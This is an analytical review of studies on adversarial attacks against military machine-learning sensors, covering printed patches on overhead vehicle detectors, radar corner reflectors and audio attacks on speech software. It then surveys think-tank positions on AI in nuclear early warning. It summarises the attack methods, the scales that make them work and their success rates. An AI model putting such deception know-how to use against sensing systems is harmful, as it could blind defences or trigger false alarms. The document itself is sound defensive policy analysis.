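An enemy who cannot edit the image has to alter the scene. The usual method is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern optimised to confuse a model wherever it appears in the picture. Zhang and colleagues used a drone to film a Jeep Wrangler in the Californian desert from up to 400 feet, with and without patches. They ran the film through three detection models trained on satellite pictures, aerial pictures of cars, and drone pictures of a Humvee. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the models.

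When the researchers pasted the patches into images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero on all three models. Printed patches had much less effect. At about 100 feet, they caused models to detect the jeep as two objects. Above that height they had no effect, because the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

The authors infer that a patch big enough to work from a realistic distance might have to be the size of a football field, which would rule out using one on a moving vehicle. They add that, at 30 frames a second, even a patch that worked 99% of the time would let the model detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. As they acknowledge in a note, that figure assumes that errors in successive frames are unrelated. This is doubtful, because the patch, the light and the angle barely change between frames, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next.

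Five of the same researchers describe what appears to be the same filming in more detail in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). They report finding no frame in which the printed patches worked as intended. The two accounts are consistent if splitting the jeep in two does not count as success. Close-up phone photographs of the patches did produce false detections, so printing had not ruined the pattern.

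Their technical details also make the failure less surprising. The patches maximised the model's total error, which is different from hiding a vehicle. On the model trained on the Humvee, the larger digital patch cut average precision, which falls when a model reports things that are not there, from 0.71 to 0.02. Average recall, which reflects the share of real vehicles found, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, so the patch mostly added false detections. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that putting such a patch on the jeep would make no practical sense as a disguise, because it would replace one detection with several. They put it there so that they could film it against many backgrounds.

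The printed size was also wrong. At the scale of the satellite pictures, the smaller patch was 48 metres wide, about the width of an American football field, but the researchers printed it at 1.2 metres. In one digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size cancelled its effect. The researchers trained only one of the eight patches with changes of scale, and that did not help.

The desert test is therefore good evidence that an attack that works on a screen may fail outdoors, but weaker evidence about how well a patch would work if an opponent designed it for a particular camera at a particular height. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that patches would remain very difficult to use in varied conditions even with far greater resources, but they call this conjecture.

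### Other tests of printed patches

A more careful attack did work from higher up. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put printed patches on the roofs of three cars and filmed them from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up (about 130 feet) and from a drone at 60 metres (about 200 feet). At 1.19 by 0.84 metres, the patches were slightly smaller than those in the desert, yet they reduced the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 75% of its level without them. The paper appeared in August 2021, the month RAND completed its research.

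Du and colleagues gave their attacker several advantages. The attacker knew the detector completely and optimised the patches on hundreds of photographs of the same street and car park, varying their size, angle and brightness. The attacker also had only one aim, to lower the detector's confidence that a car was present. This is a fairer test of what a prepared opponent could do, although an army would rarely know in advance exactly where the enemy's camera would be.

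The contrast between the two tests shows that 100 feet is not a general limit. A patch's effect depends on how many pixels it covers, which depends on the lens and the sensor as well as the height. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) account for this in the attack they describe in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. If one pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre patch is about 36 pixels across, and the camera averages away any detail smaller than a pixel. With pixels of 30 centimetres, as in the satellite pictures from the desert study, the same patch would be about seven pixels across.

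In their simulations, a patch on a vehicle's roof fooled one image model 69% of the time from heights of 19 to 30 metres, but only 4% of the time from 50 to 63 metres. They then printed the pattern and photographed it on die-cast model vehicles, at distances scaled to match similar heights. It failed in all 21 trials within the simulated range. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13%, and the simulation had predicted 12%, so the test cannot show that printing weakened the attack. The researchers make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

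Another result from Shrestha and colleagues may explain why the tests disagree. For 24 images, they compared a patch that had to work on every vehicle from every height with patches fitted to one image each. The general patch succeeded in 42% of cases, while the fitted patches succeeded in all of them, even when limited to printable colours. Shrestha and colleagues treat the fitted patches as an upper bound, because a real attacker would not have the exact image beforehand. But the gap suggests that much of the difficulty comes from not knowing how the sensor will see the object, so an opponent who could predict the view would have a much easier task.

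*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) describes printed patches that stayed effective against most targets when the researchers photographed model aircraft from different angles and distances. The physical measurements in Woo and Lee's *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) repeat those of Du and colleagues, with the same scores and total numbers of frames, so they are not a second experiment confirming the results from the street and the car park.

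*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the other half of the RAND argument, that defenders can adapt with few resources. The researchers protected a car detector for an overhead traffic camera by blacking out the backgrounds of its training pictures and pasting random patches onto the cars. This took fewer than 1,000 labelled pictures. Compared with the best existing defences, it raised the detector's confidence under attack by up to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, and confidence on ordinary pictures stayed above 0.90. They report that the gains held against printed patches. They also tested patches designed with knowledge of the defence, which many weak evaluations omit.

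These tests support a narrower claim than RAND's. Printed patches can weaken a detector from tens of metres away if the attacker has prepared for that camera, but they lose their effect as the image gets coarser. None of the tests used a camera on a high-flying aircraft or satellite, or the infrared signature of a rocket.

### Reflectors and altered voices

Zhang and colleagues ran their radar experiment entirely on a computer. They used a public collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, set in wider landscapes, to train a model to locate and identify the vehicles. They then simulated corner reflectors, three-sided metal objects that send a radar pulse straight back and show up as bright spots. A reflector one foot wide can appear as large on radar as a surface of 500 square metres.

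The model initially scored 57% on mean average precision, which measures how well it finds vehicles and identifies them. Reflectors on the vehicles lowered the score to 32%, while reflectors scattered at random made no difference. After the researchers retrained the model on pictures that included reflectors, the score recovered to 56%. This is the study's clearest demonstration of the electronic-warfare argument, because the cheap reflectors worked only until the model was updated.

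This example favours the defender, however. A bright spot in a radar image attracts attention, and simple software can find it without machine learning, so the defender would notice the trick early. Small reflectors also leave some of the vehicle's image for a retrained model to use. The paper predicts that larger reflectors could hide a vehicle completely, but it does not test them.

They also left out transmitters that spoof a radar with false echoes. They count these as a weakness of the radar, because the echoes can deceive people too, and they see no reason for an enemy to use such a transmitter merely to add noise that fools only a learned model. Digital attacks aside, they conclude that learned models do not seem to give radar imaging any new weakness that an enemy would exploit in practice.

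For intercepted speech, they compared a sophisticated attack with three crude ones. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2018, adds faint noise that makes transcription software write down a sentence of the attacker's choice. The RAND researchers recorded the phrase "we plan on retreating" and altered it so that the software wrote "continue forward", while a listener heard no difference. They then tested speaker identification on Mandarin recordings of 100 people:

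| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Muting (lower volume) | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Slowing (lower sampling rate) | 32% |

Static and slowing did more damage than the sophisticated attack, though muting did less. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence for one of their main claims, that an enemy would usually do better with older and cheaper methods. If they are right, removing the learned model's adversarial vulnerability would help the defender little.

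The comparison is unfair because Carlini and Wagner designed the sophisticated attack to fool transcription software, not to disguise a speaker. The RAND researchers confirmed that it could fool transcription software every time, using about a minute of computing for each second of sound. They tested it on disguising speakers partly because they lacked ready-made transcription models. The table therefore shows that crude changes can beat a sophisticated attack at a task it wasn't designed for.

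The attack has a serious practical weakness. It needs full knowledge of the model, and it failed when the researchers played the recording into a microphone and sent it by radio. But the radio added so much static that the software could not transcribe the unaltered recordings either, which reflects badly on the model as well as the attack. The paper also cites a newer method, FAKEBOB, that needs only the target model's outputs for trial inputs. In its inventors' tests, it succeeded 70 to 100% of the time over the air and 34 to 68% of the time when transferred to other models, though those tests took place in quiet rooms with the microphone beside the loudspeaker. The paper still concludes that attacks on speech software could be "approaching operational relevance", a much more worrying assessment than it gives for attacks on cameras and radar.

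Another result complicates the claim about simpler methods. When the researchers plotted statistical features of the recordings, the three crude changes formed separate clusters, so a defender with a large archive could recognise them. The Carlini-Wagner recordings were much harder to tell apart from normal ones. By the study's reasoning, a defender starts to adapt only after noticing an attack, so the attacks that do the most immediate damage may be less dangerous than a milder one that goes unnoticed.

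### What the study left out

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study false positives, and that they left decoys and deception for later work because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. They remark that decoys would give the defender examples on which to retrain the model. This reply is reasonable if a false alarm only wastes a few hours of an analyst's time, but it does little to address the risk in a system where one false alarm could be disastrous.

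The results also come from only a handful of the countless possible combinations of model and attack, and the researchers present their success rates as illustrations. They expect the general pattern to hold more widely because most such models, and most attacks on them, are built in similar ways.

The most important omission is attack through a computer network. An intruder who reached the data between the sensor and the model could alter it digitally, and digital attacks worked best in the experiments. The paper calls this a large area of vulnerability but excludes it because it requires a cyberattack. It also points out that an intruder with such access could do more destructive things than alter pixels.

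That is true of an intruder who wants to destroy something, but one who wants to blind a sensor without revealing the intrusion might prefer the adjusted pixels. The paper also notes that an intruder could stay in the network and manipulate data subtly. Hartnett and colleagues mention that an attacker could instead alter images in transit from the organisation that collects them to a second one that processes them.

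Later work suggests that the excluded route is more practical. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees with RAND that attacks from academic papers may fail in real conditions, but adds that, for someone with access to the network, a cyberattack on the AI part of a system is often easier than a mathematical attack on the model. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study of how the US Air Force tests its AI, describes strong cyber defence as the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

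RAND's finding of low risk therefore applies to enemies who have to work from outside the network. How far a military can rely on it depends on whether its network keeps intruders out, which the study did not test.

### Managing the weakness without curing it

Zhang and colleagues base their recommendations on the comparison with electronic warfare. They want the Pentagon to begin with each system's mission and work out whether an enemy would want to interfere, what the enemy could plausibly do, and how much the attack and the response would each cost. A weakness that is expensive to exploit and cheap to repair would not count heavily against using a model, so they do not ask the Pentagon to wait for one that nobody can fool.

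The RAND team then advises the Pentagon to protect its models' parameters and training data. The team admits that its own tests offer only modest support for this, and says the benefit should be weighed against the drawbacks of secrecy. Its advice to follow academic research and reproduce new attacks is better supported, because researchers who invent adversarial attacks, unlike hackers, usually publish them. A defender can therefore study a method before facing it in the field. The team reproduced many published attacks but failed with others, and suspected that some papers had presented only their best examples.

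For the systems themselves, they recommend exploiting the attacks' fragility. A defender can analyse the same picture at several sizes, because a patch that works at one size is unlikely to work at all of them. Speech can be resampled to defeat changes in its speed. They also favour combining different kinds of sensor, which a single trick is less likely to fool. These measures are meant to make attacks harder, and the analysts accept that a stubborn adversary will always find some way through.

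Other writers reach a similar view from computer security. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) treats the design of the surrounding system and its procedures as a defence in itself, and reserves efforts to make models robust for cases that warrant them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop with Stanford in July 2022 where experts discussed how far standard cybersecurity processes could handle weaknesses in AI (CSET 2023). Like radar engineers, software companies keep using products they know are flawed and repair them as attackers find the flaws.

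The last RAND recommendation is for support teams who would watch deployed models for unusual patterns of failure and respond quickly. The teams would shorten the unpredictable first stage of the cycle and give an enemy less reason to attack. RAND reasons that an enemy is unlikely to keep repainting a patch the size of a football field if a team can discover it within a few days.

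## What had SIPRI, CNAS and NTI concluded by 2022?

Before RAND published its comparison with electronic warfare in December 2022, analysts at the main policy institutes that study nuclear risk had settled on a middle view. They expected AI to enter nuclear warning in some form and thought it might do some good there. Under this conditional position, learned models may serve some warning tasks if developers and governments meet stated safeguards.

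The main studies appeared between May 2019 and August 2021, before ChatGPT drew attention to language models. Specialists already knew about adversarial vulnerability, but it plays a small part in most of the studies. Scarce data, opaque software and crews who trust machines too much were greater concerns.

### Who wrote the studies

SIPRI's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019) is a collection of essays by 14 experts from Europe, Russia and the United States. Its editor, Vincent Boulanin, notes that the views are the contributors' own and not the institute's. The contributors disagree about machine learning. In one chapter, Avin and Amadae call for keeping it out of nuclear surveillance, while in another Boulanin sees "major promise" for it in early warning.

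SIPRI's project ended with *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), a report by Boulanin, Saalman and three colleagues. It comes closer to an institutional position, although the five researchers take sole responsibility for its contents.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote a chapter on nuclear stability for the SIPRI book. He also wrote two longer studies with Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The defence analyst Alexander Velez-Green co-wrote the first, *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019). CNAS published only the second, *AI and International Stability* (2021). The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published Hruby and Miller's paper in August 2021. Jill Hruby had directed Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American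 nuclear weapons.

The agreement among these studies is less independent than the number of institutes suggests. Boulanin contributed to both SIPRI publications, Horowitz and Scharre co-wrote both of the others, and Hruby and Miller cite their work.

### Which warning tasks did they have in mind?

Boulanin lists three ways in which machine learning could help early warning and surveillance. Drones and other sensor platforms could recognise objects and unusual troop movements by themselves. Software could find correlations in large, varied collections of intelligence. It could also predict what an adversary will do with its nuclear forces, and help a military judge more quickly and reliably whether an attack "is or could be under way". Judging whether an attack is under way is attack assessment, though Boulanin does not call it that, and he attaches no condition to this use.

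He is much stricter about command and control. He thinks safety matters too much there to rely on software that its builders and operators only partly understand. Governments could use rule-based software to automate more of command and control, but he finds that nuclear-armed states generally agree they should not.

These two judgements are difficult to reconcile. If a model is too opaque to help manage a nuclear response, it is unclear why it should be acceptable for warning the president of an attack. A possible defence is that people can check a warning before they act on it, whereas a command system carries out its own output. But the case for learned models then depends on how well people can check those warnings in a few minutes.

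Hruby and Miller examine the warning chain in more detail. AI could speed up processing at the satellite and radar stations before the data reach NORAD, and could then combine the satellite and radar data with other intelligence. They cite a report that NORAD was already working on such a system, called Pathfinder, with a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. AI could also compare the infrared signature of a launch with those of earlier launches from the same site, which would give crews another reason to believe or doubt the alert.

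Hruby and Miller expect a larger gain against hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre and which ground radars detect late. Developers could train a model on the flight characteristics of possible missile types to predict likely targets from the path flown so far. There is little data from real flights, and Hruby and Miller warn that simulated data cannot replace it. The predictions also improve as the model receives more tracking data, but waiting for that data leaves less time for a decision.

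One of Hruby and Miller's suggestions would weaken an existing safeguard. They write that if satellites had already seen preparations at a launch site, a warning could go out before a second kind of sensor confirmed the launch. Leaders would gain time and could change course if the confirmation never came. But an opponent who staged the preparations and then deceived one sensor could get leaders to discuss retaliation before radar had checked the report. Hruby and Miller mention the risk of a false alarm, but not that an opponent could cause one deliberately.

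In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz and colleagues write that more advanced automation in early warning could reduce the risk of false alarms. By "automated" systems they generally mean rule-based ones, so this is not an endorsement of learned models. They discuss learned models only briefly and are mostly negative, writing that the tools are not mature enough to operate "independent of human control" in nuclear operations. They also doubt that cautious government bureaucracies will be among the first to adopt them.

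Hruby and Miller cite this paper for a stronger forecast, that AI in nuclear systems will probably be rule-based. They do not adopt the forecast, though it is sometimes credited to NTI. Their analysis covers both kinds of software, and they think states will inevitably consider AI for nuclear systems.

The 2020 SIPRI report also takes adoption for granted. Boulanin and colleagues question only when, how and by whom the technology will be adopted, and they expect the process to be slow and steady. They add that official sources contain little information about what nuclear-armed states plan.

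Some American officials wanted to go further than the institutes. According to Hruby and Miller, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, the head of US Northern Command, told Congress in February 2020 that he favoured keeping a person "on the loop" for missile detection, for the sake of speed. A person on the loop supervises the machine, whereas a person "in the loop" makes the final decision. The national commission whose advice Tamburrini criticises followed in 2021.

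### How much did deception count?

Horowitz and colleagues give adversarial attack the most prominence. It is the first weakness of deep learning they describe, and they note that it affects widely used neural networks. They write that adversarial training reduces the danger somewhat, but that there is "no known solution". They then describe data poisoning and the tendency of AI systems to learn behaviour their designers did not intend. They call the technology immature because of these three weaknesses. But the discussion takes up about a paragraph of a 35-page paper, and the failures they examine at length did not require an enemy to trick the software.

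The KGB built a computer program called VRYAN to track the balance of power with the United States and notify Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to feed it information that matched the leadership's belief that Washington was seeking a first-strike advantage, and its assessments then reinforced that belief. The effect resembles data poisoning, except that the distorted data came from the Soviet Union's own officers, so guarding the data against intruders would not have prevented it.

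During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say on firing, but they believed incorrect signals from their automated radars. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Horowitz and colleagues conclude that putting a person in charge does not by itself make automation safe.

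They also point out that nobody has data on what reliably precedes a surprise nuclear attack. A learned model could at best detect that an adversary was behaving unusually, and a country preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to launch under attack. This problem limits forecasts made before any launch more than it limits software that classifies launches, which can learn from real ones.

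In their 2021 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre say even less about deception. They mention that deep learning has significant vulnerabilities, but they base their argument about early warning on other problems. Rare events such as a nuclear attack provide few examples, models often fail when conditions change, and people defer to machines. Deep-learning systems may be too unreliable for safety-critical work even in the conditions they were designed for. They see "clear value" in tools that search for early signs of aggression, but urge caution about using AI in early warning.

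Almost all of these concerns would apply even if nobody tried to deceive the model. More data and better testing could address them, at least in principle, but would not protect against an opponent who studies the finished model and looks for weaknesses the tests missed.

The summary of the 2019 SIPRI volume warns that an intelligent adversary could defeat AI systems with a cyberattack "or even a simple sensor spoofing trick". Rule-based software is also vulnerable to spoofing, so this is no reason to prefer it. Boulanin's chapter, however, suggests that machine learning could make nuclear delivery systems more resistant to spoofing. Both could be right, since a model might learn to recognise familiar kinds of jamming but still fail on an input designed to fool it.

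The executive summary of the 2020 report warns that AI failure or misuse could escalate a crisis, but it does not mention deception. Boulanin and colleagues find it hard to imagine AI alone causing nuclear use, because political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much. That is probably true of most crises, but it gives little guidance to an engineer deciding whether to use a learned model to process data from a warning radar.

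Hruby and Miller come closest to the engineering-risk position. They count data corruption, by which they mean poisoning and adversarial inputs, among five technical risks of AI. They also call attacks that poison, misdirect or disable an opponent's systems "a known commodity" of military and intelligence work. RAND made a similar argument a year later about the search for hidden equipment, but Hruby and Miller write about nuclear systems and consider both missed attacks and false alarms. An adversary might tamper with images or signals to hide a launch, and a third party might fake signs of an incoming attack as a diversion. They add that such tampering is harder to detect and repair because learned models are opaque.

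Yet on the specific risks of AI in early warning, they emphasise mistaken output from sparse training data and the difficulty of catching it in time. They do not estimate how much deception would add to the risk, and neither do the other authors, perhaps because ordinary unreliability was already reason enough for caution. Their studies therefore leave open what they would recommend for a model that was highly reliable in normal use but still easy for a capable opponent to fool.

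### China and the fear of missing an attack

The studies also differ on which error a state should fear more. Horowitz and colleagues draw on a 2018 article about China by Lora Saalman, who later co-wrote the SIPRI report. By their account, Chinese officials gave priority to avoiding false negatives because they feared missing a sudden attack with few warning signs, whereas American officials worried first about false positives. China was investing in AI decision aids partly to recognise a disarming attack sooner.

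China's warning equipment gave grounds for this fear. Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that China still relied entirely on ground-based sensors, and that Russia was helping it build a warning system that would probably include satellites.

A simple calculation shows how this preference would change a model's exposure to deception. Suppose that software estimates a probability *p* that an attack is real. Let *M* be the harm from missing a real attack and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Raising the alarm makes sense when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). A government that considers a false alarm nine times as harmful as a missed attack would set the threshold at 90%. One that considers a missed attack nine times as harmful would set it at 10%. (The ratios are invented, and none of the studies gives such figures.)

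To fake an attack on the second country, an opponent would only have to push the model's estimate above 10%. To hide a real attack, the opponent would have to push it below 10%, which would usually be harder. So a state that fears missing an attack can use a low threshold to guard against concealment, but this makes false alarms easier to cause.

Horowitz and colleagues expect the countries least sure of their ability to retaliate to take the most risks with automation, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) makes the same connection. If they are right, the states with the strongest reason to adopt a machine-learning model early would also be the least willing to wait for the safeguards. The evidence about China is limited to what officials and military writers said they feared, and does not establish how any Chinese warning system is configured.

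### Would the proposed safeguards reach attack assessment?

Many of the remedies concern the decision to launch, which comes after attack assessment. Horowitz and Scharre propose confidence-building measures, steps that rivals take to lower the risk of accidental war. Their precedents include the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. For nuclear forces, they suggest that governments promise strict human control over every launch decision and keep crews on any launch platform that can return to base. They present these as ideas for discussion, not formal recommendations.

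A government could keep both promises and still use a learned model to tell the president that missiles were coming. A human would still make the launch decision, but it might depend on a classification that nobody had time to check. The same problem weakens the legally binding agreements on human control mentioned in the SIPRI volume's summary, and Hruby and Miller's suggested declaration that humans will always authorise nuclear use.

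Other measures in the SIPRI volume would make errors less harmful. Keeping nuclear forces at lower alert would give people more time to discover that a warning was false, whether the error came from a learned model, a rule or a faulty chip. But it would not help crews notice a real attack that an opponent had concealed. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues added a broader programme of teaching officials and industry what AI can and cannot do, increasing transparency between nuclear-armed states, working together on the problems AI raises, and agreeing on concrete limits to AI in nuclear forces. Those limits could cover attack assessment, but the executive summary does not specify what they would be.

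Testing would affect the model more directly. Horowitz and Scharre fear that competition will tempt militaries to deploy systems too soon, so they suggest that governments commit publicly to rigorous testing, explain how they test, agree on common standards and share civilian research on AI safety. They acknowledge that a rival that learned to test better could also field more effective weapons. Adversarial vulnerability adds another difficulty, because a detailed account of the attacks a model had survived would show an opponent which attacks nobody had tried. Horowitz and Scharre propose disclosing only the general process, which would reduce that risk but give outsiders less reason to believe the results.

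Hruby and Miller are the most specific about deception. They want developers to test AI rigorously against poisoning and adversarial inputs before it is deployed in a nuclear system, and operators to keep checking it afterward so that they discover an attack promptly. They also call for fail-safe designs and, where security permits, openly published research. For early warning, they ask for transparent and understandable models. They say that neither such models nor the procedures for testing them existed in 2021.

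Horowitz and colleagues make the more modest proposal of changing what crews see. In the 1983 Soviet false alarm, duty officer Stanislav Petrov's screen flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellites had measured only flashes of light. A screen that reported a "flash" would have left the interpretation to him, though it would have added a step. This is harder to apply to a learned classifier, whose purpose is to interpret the data, but developers could show the measurements beside the label. That would help against an adversarial example if a person could see what the model had missed.

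### What would have changed their minds?

None of these studies sets a standard that a learned model must meet to be used in attack assessment. Horowitz and colleagues give part of the reason when they write that the possible consequences of nuclear war make it difficult to estimate "how safe is safe enough". Readers can only infer from each study's objections what evidence would satisfy its authors.

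Boulanin objects to machine learning in command and control because it is opaque. If he applied the same standard to attack assessment, he would require a model whose workings engineers and operators could understand. Its errors would be easier to investigate, but an opponent could still deceive it by exploiting a rule that everyone understands.

Before accepting machine learning in nuclear warning, Horowitz and colleagues would need either a solution to adversarial attack or convincing evidence that people can control the model. Their wording permits human control as an answer, because they object to learned models working without it. But their account of the Patriot crews means a formal right to overrule the machine would not be enough. A government would have to show, in realistic exercises, that crews notice and reject wrong outputs under time pressure.

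Judging by their later paper, Horowitz and Scharre would probably ask for adequate data, thorough testing under changed conditions, and operators who understood the model's limits. Adequate data is the hardest of these to supply for an event that has never happened. Boulanin and colleagues would look to an agreement among nuclear-armed states about which uses to allow, and their summary sets no technical test.

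Hruby and Miller's conditions come closest to something an engineer could check, but they do not state how many attacks a model must withstand or how strong those attacks should be. This matters because the history of published defences shows that passing a weak test proves little. A strict standard, such as proof that a model would withstand anything an opponent could do to a launch, would exclude learned models as long as no such proof existed. A looser standard, such as surviving known attacks and repairing the model after new ones, would make the conditional position resemble the one RAND took in 2022.

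The table sets out the positions as of 2021. The authors did not use the label "conditional" themselves.

| Study | Stance | Warning tasks allowed | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulanin's chapter in the SIPRI volume, 2019 | Favourable in warning; opposed to opaque algorithms in command and control | Surveillance, intelligence analysis, help in identifying an attack | Algorithms that people can understand (for command and control) |
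| Horowitz and colleagues, 2019 | Conditional, close to exclusion for unsupervised models | Flagging unusual activity, under human control | Human control, training, displays that show what sensors measured |
| Boulanin and colleagues, 2020 | Conditional; adoption likely but slow | Not specified in the summary | Awareness, transparency, cooperation, agreed limits |
| CNAS, 2021 | Conditional, with caution about early warning | Searching for early signs of aggression; decision aids | Testing, training, human control of launch |
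| Hruby and Miller, 2021 | Conditional, close to the engineering-risk position | Detection, sensor fusion, tracking, attack characterisation | Tests against deception, continuous checks, understandable models, fail-safe design |

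## How have positions changed since 2022?

Since 2022, policy institutes have changed their focus more than their views. Their newer studies focus less on software that classifies sensor data and more on language models, advice to commanders and the meaning of "human control". A few writers have become more hopeful about AI in nuclear warning, but not because anyone has found a reliable defence against deception. Governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions but have paid little attention to whether an opponent could mislead the software those people use.

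The studies are harder to compare because their authors changed. Vladislav Chernavskikh wrote SIPRI's 2024 survey and co-wrote three more of its papers in 2025, but he did not work on the institute's 2020 report. Lora Saalman co-wrote both that report and the last of the 2025 papers. Neither Hruby nor Miller is an author of NTI's 2025 study. CNAS returned to the topic in February 2025 with *Averting AI Armageddon*, whose four authors had not written the center's earlier papers. Only Michael Horowitz's work allows a direct comparison, because he published on the subject in 2019, 2021 and 2026.

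### Attention moved to language models

The research organisation CNA produced one of the first studies to appear after ChatGPT, commissioned by the State Department's arms control bureau. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) start from the expectation that the United States, Russia and China will all explore nuclear uses of AI as they look for an advantage. They identify ways AI could raise the risk of nuclear war, ways it could lower it, and effects that could do either. According to CNA's summary, three of the challenges that could raise the risk stem from AI's technical characteristics.

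SIPRI's 2024 survey cites the study for two opposite mistakes that people make with machine advice. Operators who distrust a model may ignore intelligence that it has combined correctly, while those who rely on it too heavily may escalate on a missile warning without checking further. Most of the survey's technical discussion covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Armed forces had begun to try them. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima in 2023 to study generative AI, and China was reportedly using Baidu's Ernie Bot in combat simulations. These models sometimes invent facts, and the CIA's chief technology officer suggested treating them like a "crazy, drunk friend".

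SIPRI's survey still discusses the older worry about deception, in one paragraph. It describes data poisoning and the manipulation of inputs, and judges defences against such attacks "generally inadequate". This judgement is second-hand, based on a 2024 commentary by Alice Saltini for the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, and on an earlier edition of the NIST survey. SIPRI also cites research on cyber defence which found that making a model harder to fool often makes it worse at detecting new kinds of threat. If the same is true of missile warning, a model hardened against deception might be less likely to recognise an unfamiliar missile.

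SIPRI's focus moved further from sensors in June 2025 with *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, which sets aside nuclear command systems and delivery vehicles to examine AI in conventional forces. It does so because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, including early-warning satellites. A country that suffered a cyberattack on such a satellite might think the attacker was trying to disable its nuclear deterrent. Its assessment of deception matches that of the 2024 survey. The paper calls machine learning "particularly susceptible" to attacks on its integrity, which could lead it to misjudge a threat.

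The institute's October 2025 report explains part of the new interest in language models. Su and colleagues point out that there have been too few nuclear crises to train a model on, and conclude that this "compels reliance" on language models, which learn from text on every subject. Their argument is plausible for software that advises leaders in a crisis, but not for software that classifies launches, which can be trained on real launches. Several studies and war games they cite found that language models could contribute to escalation. This is evidence against letting a language model recommend a response, but it has little bearing on whether another kind of model can tell an ICBM from a space rocket.

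To poison a launch classifier, an attacker has to reach a guarded archive of infrared recordings. A language model, by contrast, learns from text from a vast number of sources, so an attacker may be able to plant false material without breaking into anything. Su and colleagues warn that corrupted training data could skew a decision-support system's output, and that the system's opacity would make the corruption hard to notice.

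*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a 2025 NTI study by Shaw, Williams and colleagues, widens the idea of deception again, to include deceiving people. It describes "mass microtargeting", in which an adversary uses commercial data and AI to send tailored messages to large numbers of individuals. The targets could be the staff who run nuclear forces, and the messages could reach them by personal phone or email, where their employer would not see them. Removing learned models from the warning system would not prevent this. Shaw and colleagues also say that language models create new routes for data poisoning.

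All this suggests that attention has moved from classifiers to language models and decision support. The earlier question remains unsettled. Neither SIPRI's 2024 survey nor its October 2025 report cites an experiment in which anyone tried to fool a missile-warning model, so the institute had no more direct evidence on that point than it did in 2020.

### From whether to use AI to where

In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues treated the adoption of AI in nuclear forces as a matter of time. SIPRI's 2024 survey is more doubtful, saying that the integration of advanced AI into military forces "should not be seen as inevitable". Its reasons include deception, unreliable output, scarce data, expensive chips and old equipment that is hard to connect to new software. It also repeats the forecast, which Hruby and Miller had cited, that nuclear-armed states will probably keep to rule-based software.

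The October 2025 report differs from the earlier publication mostly in tone, at least on warning systems. Its summary appears to reverse the earlier position by opening with the "rapid integration" of AI into nuclear and related systems, but the evidence in the report is weaker than that phrase. Su and colleagues describe new early-warning radars and satellites in China, and India's reported talks with Russia about buying a long-range radar. They say that nobody has yet directly associated AI with these efforts, although several nuclear-armed states have explored its use in early warning.

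The main question has changed more clearly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command Control Communications* (2025), a primer for a workshop, examines which AI tools are already in NC3 and which might be added. The workshop was about how new AI could affect deterrence over the next five years. That starting point leaves little room to argue that learned models should be kept out altogether.

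Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, propose rules in two tiers. All nuclear-armed states would first promise to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. They would then tell each other which nuclear systems worried them most, and agree on technical limits for AI in those systems. The scheme is based on a proposal for autonomous weapons that would ban some and restrict the rest. It would allow states to exclude learned models from attack assessment and still use them to maintain missiles or analyse satellite photographs, but Su, Chernavskikh and Wan do not say whether states should do so.

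They list early warning separately from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and note that principles agreed for one may not suit the other. A treaty on AI in "command and control" could therefore exclude warning sensors, depending on how its drafters defined the term.

Boulanin asked where AI belonged as early as 2019, when he welcomed machine learning in early warning and opposed it in command and control. That has since become the usual question, along with what people must do themselves. The October 2025 report finds broad agreement that people should control nuclear decisions, but no agreement on which actions that covers. Some governments may mean that a person must approve each step, and others that a person can supervise and intervene. For conventional weapons, the United States avoids the word "control" and asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", while Russia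 rejects international discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement".

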